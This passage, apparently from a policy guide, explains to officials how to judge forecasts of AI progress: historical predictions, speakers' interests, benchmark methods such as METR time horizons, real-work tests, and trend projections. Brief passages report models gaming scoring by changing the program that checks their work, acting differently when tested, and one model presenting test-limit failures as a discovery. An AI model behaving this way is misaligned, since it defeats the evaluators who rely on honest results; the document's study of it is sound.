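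Neither man was selling AI products, though both depended on research grants. Simon's mistake was mainly about evidence. His programs proved theorems in logic, where the rules are clear, and he assumed that similar methods would work for the rest of what people do. The question about earlier predictions would have helped by 1967. In 1957 Simon had said that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, and ten years later chess programs were still far from that level. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

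These failures show that brilliant researchers can be wrong about AI by decades, but not that present forecasts are wrong. People remember Simon's and Minsky's forecasts because they were so wrong, so the two are hardly a fair sample. Simon also made his forecasts without a machine that could do a day's work in any profession.

Governments have checked such promises before. In 1964, American agencies that had funded research on machine translation, much of it from Russian, wanted to know whether to continue. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. ALPAC studied the supply of human translators, their pay and the demand for their work, and had readers rate human and machine translations for clarity and accuracy. Its 1966 report concluded that machine translation was slower, less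 accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It recommended research on language and on tools to help translators. The agencies mostly accepted the conclusions about machine translation and ignored the recommendation, and American funding for machine translation nearly vanished for more than a decade.

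Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his report in 1973. He divided the field into automation for practical tasks, computer models of the brain, and work on general-purpose robots meant to link the two. He saw value in the first two and very little in the third. He argued that programs that did well on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities until a new government programme revived it in the 1980s. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main purpose, the study of intelligence in its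 own right.

Both reports described the systems of their day fairly. ALPAC's is the better model because it compared machines with people on quality and price. Lighthill relied on reading and conversation, although his point about the explosive growth in possibilities a program must search was a technical insight. But both reports, or their readers, wrongly treated a verdict on current systems as a verdict on the whole field. Within four years of the ALPAC report, the US Air Force was using a translation program called Systran, which the European Commission adopted in 1976. Neither report specified a result that should lead funders to reconsider.

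Sceptics who did give dates have been wrong too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his exams and bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of them before 2029. OpenAI's next model got an A on the same exam that March. Caplan had staked his own money and a very good betting record, so he was presumably sincere. But sceptics have won bets as well. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won.

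### What an interest does to a statement

The signatories of the letter to von der Leyen treated the executives' financial interests as a reason to set their statements aside. That is half right. An interested person's statement carries less weight because he might have made it anyway. Suppose an official gives a claim a 20% chance, and thinks a company head would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing him make it should raise her estimate only to 22%:

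(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

The numbers are invented, but the principle applies generally. A statement that someone would make whether or not it was true is nearly worthless as evidence, so the official should consider the claim about as likely as before, not false. The people with the most to gain are also often the only ones who have seen the newest models.

Now suppose that making the statement would harm the speaker's interests, so that he would make it 30% of the time if it were true and only 5% if it were false. The same calculation raises her estimate from 20% to 60%. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that damaged the person who made them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI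 later dropped its threat to take them.) His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

AI companies have a financial incentive to make bold predictions. Investors pay for future profits, so a company that expects to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", as Anthropic put it to the White House, is worth more than one that expects to sell better office software. Companies have to be more careful in a share prospectus, because misleading buyers there can lead to lawsuits. In the United States, the usual legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover a company's first public offering. Officials should therefore compare what a chief executive says on stage with what the company says in its prospectus.

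A company's policy requests are also informative. In its submission, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, AI assistance for practically every federal worker who handles text, images, audio or video, and tighter controls on chip sales to China. The first two would help it grow, and the third would hold back its Chinese rivals. Anthropic later noted in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the government's recommendations reflected its own. But it had also asked for stronger government testing, and it accepted that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Such testing could cost the company money and delay its products, so its support for testing deserves more weight.

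People who distrust AI companies often suspect that the companies want regulation because small competitors can't afford to comply. Amodei has moved from supporting transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois to asking for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Whether such rules would give Anthropic an advantage over smaller competitors depends on whom they cover. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is unlikely to drive out start-ups. Requiring every developer to have a licence would be much stronger grounds for suspicion.

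The September 2026 call for a slowdown is harder to assess. On 12 September Amodei urged rival companies to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside them. He also wanted an exemption from American competition law so that they could coordinate. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk backed him the same day, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely. An agreed slowdown would let the leading AI companies keep their lead while spending less, so asking for one is less clearly against their interest than it seems. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements. The offer to admit evaluators is more convincing, because they could discover that a company's claims are false.

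Four days later von der Leyen adopted the call. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as quoted in Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026). She had better grounds than in May 2025, because this time the executives were asking for something that might cost them money and she could point to recent incidents with AI agents. But her reasoning was much the same, and Zuckerberg's objection shows that the developers did not all agree. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) does list work with partner countries on evaluating models and verifying claims about them.

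Critics have their own interests too. Campaign groups need attention and donations, whether they warn of catastrophe or of hype, and a researcher who has argued for years that language models can't reason will find it embarrassing to change her mind. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Shrishak, an ICCL fellow, and Birhane, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, describe how they think hype harms the public. Their examples include a Commission chatbot project at about €7 million over three years, and data centres that used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. People who worry about such harms have a motive to doubt that AI will achieve much. But the electricity figure would be true even if human-level AI arrived in 2027, and an official can check it whatever Shrishak and Birhane's motives are.

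Officials should examine their own department's interests in the same way. Von der Leyen's statement helped her argue for the budget she wanted, and a forecast of slow progress is just as convenient for a ministry that does not want to pay for preparations.

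## Measuring what present systems can do

An official assessing whether AI will match typical workers by 2030 can start by measuring how close it is now. For a claim about 20 occupations, that means comparing AI with people in each one. One comparison might cover payroll clerks, who calculate wages, correct tax codes and deal with staff who think their pay is wrong.

### A fair test against payroll clerks

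To gather tasks, the organisers could first ask 30 employers for the payroll work of one ordinary week, remove names and bank details, and draw 100 assignments at random. Random selection matters because whoever chooses the tasks can influence the result. An AI company would choose well-defined calculations, while a trade union might choose a phone call from an angry employee about missing overtime pay. The organisers also have to keep the assignments that are hard to grade, or they will test only the kind of work AI does best.

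The comparison group should be clerks with average experience, who receive their normal wage and a bonus for good work. Without the bonus, they may give up on hard assignments, which would make the AI look better by comparison. Clerks and AI should get the same instructions, files and software. Neither will know an employer's habits as well as existing staff do, so the test compares AI with a competent newcomer. The organisers must also decide whether the clerks may use AI, because beating clerks who have its help is a higher standard than matching clerks who don't.

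No AI developer should see the assignments beforehand, because a model could learn the answers in training. Such a test, called a held-out test, is difficult to keep secret because most frontier models run on their developer's computers, so the developer receives the questions the first time the test is run. The contract has to forbid the company from storing the questions or training on them, and the organisers should still write new ones for the next round.

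For a fair test, testers also need to connect the model to the spreadsheet, payroll software and email. They do this through a program called a scaffold, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They should adjust the scaffold on practice assignments, then keep it unchanged during the test. They also have to fix the number of attempts. A model with a 30% chance of getting an assignment right has about an 88% chance of getting it right at least once in six independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88). The higher figure is only useful to an employer who can tell which of the six payslips is correct, and checking that may take as long as doing the work.

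Payroll managers then grade the results without knowing who produced them. Somebody should first put all the work into one format, because AI writing is often easy to recognise. Two managers should grade each piece separately to show how often managers disagree. Letting a model grade would be cheaper, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test by the research group Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

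Suppose the managers prefer the AI's work in 55 of the 100 assignments. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

so the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, and the AI may be slightly worse than the clerks. It would take about 400 assignments to halve the margin. The organisers should publish the range together with the model's name, the date and the cost per assignment. They should count serious errors separately, because an AI that does better on average but occasionally pays someone £40,000 by mistake can't yet replace a clerk.

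### The time horizon, step by step

A percentage score means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, and 60% on one benchmark may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4). Each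 model then attempts every task six times. The tasks have clear criteria for success, so a computer can score them.

METR next relates success to the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = k × (ln H − ln t)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the *H* and *k* that best fit the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

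GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted METR's first estimates in *tdko's Shortform*: 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80%, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 4, so

ln 4 = k × (ln 137 − ln 25), which gives k ≈ 0.815

The same curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 26% of eight-hour tasks and 9% of those that take a 40-hour week. It predicts 99% success only on tasks that a person could do in half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. But for an employer who can't tolerate errors, the horizon at high success rates is more relevant, and it is a small fraction of the widely reported one.

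A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long AI works on its own, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could already hand them over to AI.

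The people METR times are also new to the problem. An employee who knows the software well might finish one of METR's two-hour tasks much sooner, so an AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of that employee's work.

### The latest horizons and their error ranges

The first three rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised METR's estimates in January after the test grew from 170 to 228 tasks. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

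| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

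Revising the test raised GPT-5's estimate by more than an hour and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) said the true figure for Opus 4.5 could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The note still used the older estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate ranges suggest, because all the models face the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise all their estimates.

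The ranges widen because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. The curve's position depends on where failures begin, so if a model fails only a few tasks, those few determine its horizon. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks was unreliable.

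Replacing test tasks is slow and expensive. Adding a single 40-hour task would cost £12,000 if five specialists were timed on it at £60 an hour. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so that figure is less certain than the one-hour horizon of early 2025, when METR could time people on most of the relevant tasks.

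Outside statisticians and bloggers have found further weaknesses:

- METR leaves out people who attempted a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way.
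- Task length is a poor guide to difficulty in part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models and found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.
- A handful of tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours. Only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered, so a developer could raise its model's horizon a good deal by training it on similar ones.

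None of this casts doubt on the large rise since 2025, because Opus 4.6's lowest plausible time horizon is three times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's highest. But a minister shouldn't rank two recent models on a difference of an hour or two, and should say that any horizon quoted is for software work.

### Tests on real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions, involve no colleagues and have answers that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

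The November update therefore included some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

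Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It collected tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. For each task, it listed the same requirements it would apply to an employee and graded the results by hand. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks, so failing one task completely lowers a model's score by nine points.

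In November Epoch again tested six models. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two of Anthropic's models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Hong found that in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

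The 65% and 82% figures do not measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that make the work usable. A manager would have sent back every piece in the October round. When Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a chart from examples of Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer produced a simple one.

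Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes AI look worse than it is. If testers drop each task once AI has mastered it, no model will ever meet the standard on any remaining task, even as AI takes over more of the job. A government that repeats such a test should keep the solved tasks and report how many there are.

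Epoch also combines benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The index didn't reveal the 17-point gap in office work, and it can also hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous versions overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable. Astra led in mathematics, with a record 170, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A department choosing a model to maintain its software would have made the wrong choice if it had picked the one with the higher overall score.

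The companies' own figures also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons for real work inside the companies. At 80% success, its estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

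A gap that size probably has several causes. Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons calculated from Epoch's index, not horizons METR had measured, and that conversion adds error. Employees also give AI tasks that depend on things only they know. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's and Epoch's results, so an official who has only a benchmark score should assume that AI will do worse in an office than on the benchmark.

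### What government bodies have measured

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published the main results of its first two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In early 2024 models could do about a tenth of the cybersecurity tasks the institute considers suitable for an apprentice, and by late 2025 they could do half. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. The success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. In biology, the best models were up to 90% better than experts with doctorates at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

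The institute has since tested whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. It built an imitation company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. With the same budget for each model, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, in three of its ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The results are still good evidence of rapid improvement, because the network and the scoring stayed the same.

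In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Many of its published evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model. In May 2026 CAISI put a newer DeepSeek model about eight months behind the frontier. The American government has a stake in that finding, but Epoch, which doesn't work for the government, found that models whose weights anyone can download had a similar lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

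These results matter for security policy, but they don't establish how close AI is to human level. Breaking into networks is a small part of human work, and a model's lead over a Chinese competitor doesn't show how close it is to matching an accountant. To learn whether AI can do ordinary jobs, a government would have to commission tests like the one for payroll clerks, or ask the institutes to run them.

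NIST may help with part of this measurement. On 27 July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, which is to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because NIST hasn't released the questions, developers can't train their models on them, but outsiders also can't check them for mistakes, which are common even in published tests. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. NIST could let independent specialists inspect its questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set once it has been replaced.

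### Why scores come out too high

People post test questions on the internet and discuss the answers, so both can end up in a model's training data. Testers call this contamination, and it can raise a model's score because a remembered answer gets the same mark as one the model worked out. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination in widely used benchmarks.

A simple way to check for contamination is to test models on new problems of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems that matched the style and difficulty of a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop. So contamination can explain some suspicious scores,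 but sceptics can't assume it explains all of them.

A company can also train a model for a particular test without seeing its questions. If investors and journalists watch one benchmark, a developer has good reason to train its model on thousands of similar problems, which will raise the score faster than the model's ability at anything else. Models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring, for instance by changing the program that checks their work. METR searches for such cases with software and by hand, and several reviewers examine the suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon.

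A high score on a narrow test is also easy to overinterpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover). These results are remarkable, but they don't show that Astra could do practical work such as running a payroll. The team behind ARC-AGI-3 called its score a real advance in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents. OpenAI also tested Astra with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product, but it could also account for part of the improvement on OpenAI's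 chart.

Benchmarks lose their value once models approach full marks, which testers call saturation. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Models had begun to score near the top of MMLU, a broad exam, before a harder one called Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025. The best model scored 13.4% on the new exam at its release and 44.7% by the following spring, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Flat scores on an old benchmark may therefore reflect a lack of harder questions rather than a slowdown in progress.

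### Why scores come out too low

A model can fail because the testers did a poor job. When METR moved to a new scaffold, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-4o on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. The change made little difference for most models, but a tester who tries only one set-up cannot tell whether it affects the model being tested.

A test's budget matters more when models reason in writing, because this uses compute. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. A ministry that tests AI with a cheap subscription may conclude that it can't do something a criminal could make it do with £1,000.

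GPT-6 Astra mistook a limit in the test for a lack of ability when Epoch asked it to run an experiment on other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake. They can catch it by reading a sample of the failed runs before publishing the score, and by repeating the test with a higher limit to see whether the result changes.

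Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

Even a well-run test covers only the models the testers can access, which may not include a company's best. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. When it last updated its original set of horizons in May, it listed three recent models it had not yet measured and warned readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable systems.

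An official should therefore treat success and failure differently. If AI does well on new assignments that its developer never saw, and blind graders confirm it, at least one system has the ability. If it does badly, the result shows only that this model failed with these tools and this budget on that date. Before anyone tells a minister that AI can't do the work, the testers should invite the developer to try the practice assignments with its own tools, then rerun the secret ones themselves with the developer's best set-up.

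## Projecting trends to the claimed date

A test result describes AI on the day of the test, but the claim is about 2030. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to extend a trend. METR's time horizon suits this because it has grown by a fairly steady percentage for years. If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

where *H₀* is the horizon at the start. Rearranging the formula gives the number of months needed to reach a target length:

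t = d × log₂(target ÷ H₀)

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example because it came out in November 2025, which leaves a year of later results to check the projection against. METR first put its 50% horizon at about 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure given in the introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's designers. A working month is 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve), so reaching it from 4.8 hours takes 5.1 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, METR's original estimate, the horizon reaches a working month after 36 months, in November 2028, while a four-month doubling time shortens that to about 20 months, in the summer of 2027.

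So far, the faster rate has matched the results more closely. By METR's November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. The horizon had doubled about three times in a year, or once every four months. At the slower rate, it would have reached only 16 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during that year and because capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title.

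The table below starts again from 40 hours in November 2026.

| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.1 | early 2028 | summer 2027 |
| Working month | 80% | 4.5 | summer 2029 | spring 2028 |
| Working month | 99% | 10.2 | late 2032 | spring 2030 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 5.6 | early 2030 | autumn 2028 |
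| Working year | 80% | 8.1 | summer 2031 | summer 2029 |

The rows for 80% and 99% assume that Astra's success falls with task length as GPT-5's did. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so reaching a given task length at 80% takes 2.5 more doublings than at 50%. Its 99% horizon was about 1/280 of its 50% horizon, which adds eight doublings instead. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may have widened since. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, put the best public models at a bit over an hour at 80%, when METR's older tasks could no longer measure them reliably at 50%. A commenter on another post, *METR Time Horizons*, found this odd because the two horizons had previously moved together. If the 80% horizon is now a tenth of the 50% horizon, the 80% dates in the table should be another three to six months later.

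Doubling the target, or halving the starting value, moves the date by only one doubling, which is four to seven months. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole projection, so an official should check that number first. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times a year, while one that doubles every 3.5 months, the rate METR found for recent models, grows about ten times. Between November 2026 and the end of 2030, a seven-month doubling time allows seven doublings, which would give a horizon of about 5,000 hours. A four-month doubling time allows twelve, which would give about 100 working years. Nobody could measure a horizon that long, and its meaning would be unclear because no one does a single task that lasts longer than a career.

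### What the projection leaves out

On software tasks like METR's, even the slower rate gives AI a good chance of completing three-month projects by early 2029. Whether it could run a payroll office or a law firm by then depends on how closely AI's progress in other work matches its progress in software. If Naam's estimates are right, horizons for real work inside AI companies are 33 to 41 times shorter than benchmark horizons. That is about five doublings, so real work would lag 20 months behind at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one. These lags assume both horizons grow equally fast, which nobody has shown.

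Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives one reason for doubt. Progress on three of its four measures sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, but progress on the fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2, did not. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for these problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. AI may therefore improve more slowly at tasks that companies don't train it for.

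The formula also gives no reason for the doubling to continue. Growth toward a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks much like steady doubling. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start, a change far too small to see within METR's error ranges. So steady doubling to date doesn't rule out progress levelling off after another three or four doublings.

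### Trends that have already bent

The clearest changes in trend so far have been accelerations. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizon has grown 40% faster since October 2024. Both accelerations began around when the first reasoning models appeared.

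This acceleration may not continue. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much compute as pre-training, which they could do only once. The lasting effect would be to bring the older trend forward by less than a year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, notes that the rate of progress of OpenAI's models roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same, but not until late 2025. If both companies made the same improvement at different times, the frontier seemed to accelerate twice only because a different company had taken the lead.

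In November 2026 a much sharper change appeared in pre-training, which developers measure by its loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to the last one, and takes the negative natural logarithm. If the model gave "chocolate" a 50% chance, the result is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11, so a lower loss is better. The loss is the average over every token (a word or part of one) in the test text. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

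In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code, which he wrote gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a then-unreleased OpenAI model (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance and Astra gave it 47%.

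Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plotted the loss of OpenAI's models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines fitted best with the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed more than six years to get from its 2025 model o3's loss of 0.902 to Astra's 0.761.

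There are good reasons not to project the new slope far. Only a few of the 13 models came after the bend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. That alone can change the loss, and the published figures may not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

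Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. The bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in roughly those terms. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss fell from 0.279 in June 2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, and its best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. These losses were measured on different text from OpenAI's, so they are on a different scale. The second decline was nearly three times as fast as the first, but a released model and an unreleased one are not quite comparable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's acceleration is less clear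 than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

Overall ability also didn't speed up when the loss trend bent, on either Epoch's index or METR's own capability index. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a possible reason: models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer to solve a problem. OpenAI may have gained mostly from that skill until 2025 and mostly from pre-training since, so total progress could have been steady even as the loss trend bent. The earlier models support the first half of this explanation. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored 137. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", as quoted in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes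 Claude's Loss Curve*.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of models' progress does not show up as lower loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as ability across the open frontier as a whole (52%, with a 95% range of 35–75%). So roughly half of the improvement in those models came from something other than better prediction of text.

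Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range within about four months at the new rate, or in one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. But he doesn't specify which capabilities, and no one has a tested rule for predicting from a model's loss whether it can do somebody's job. The loss figures are strong evidence that a trend can change within months, but they are much weaker evidence of when AI will match people.

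### Compute, efficiency and money

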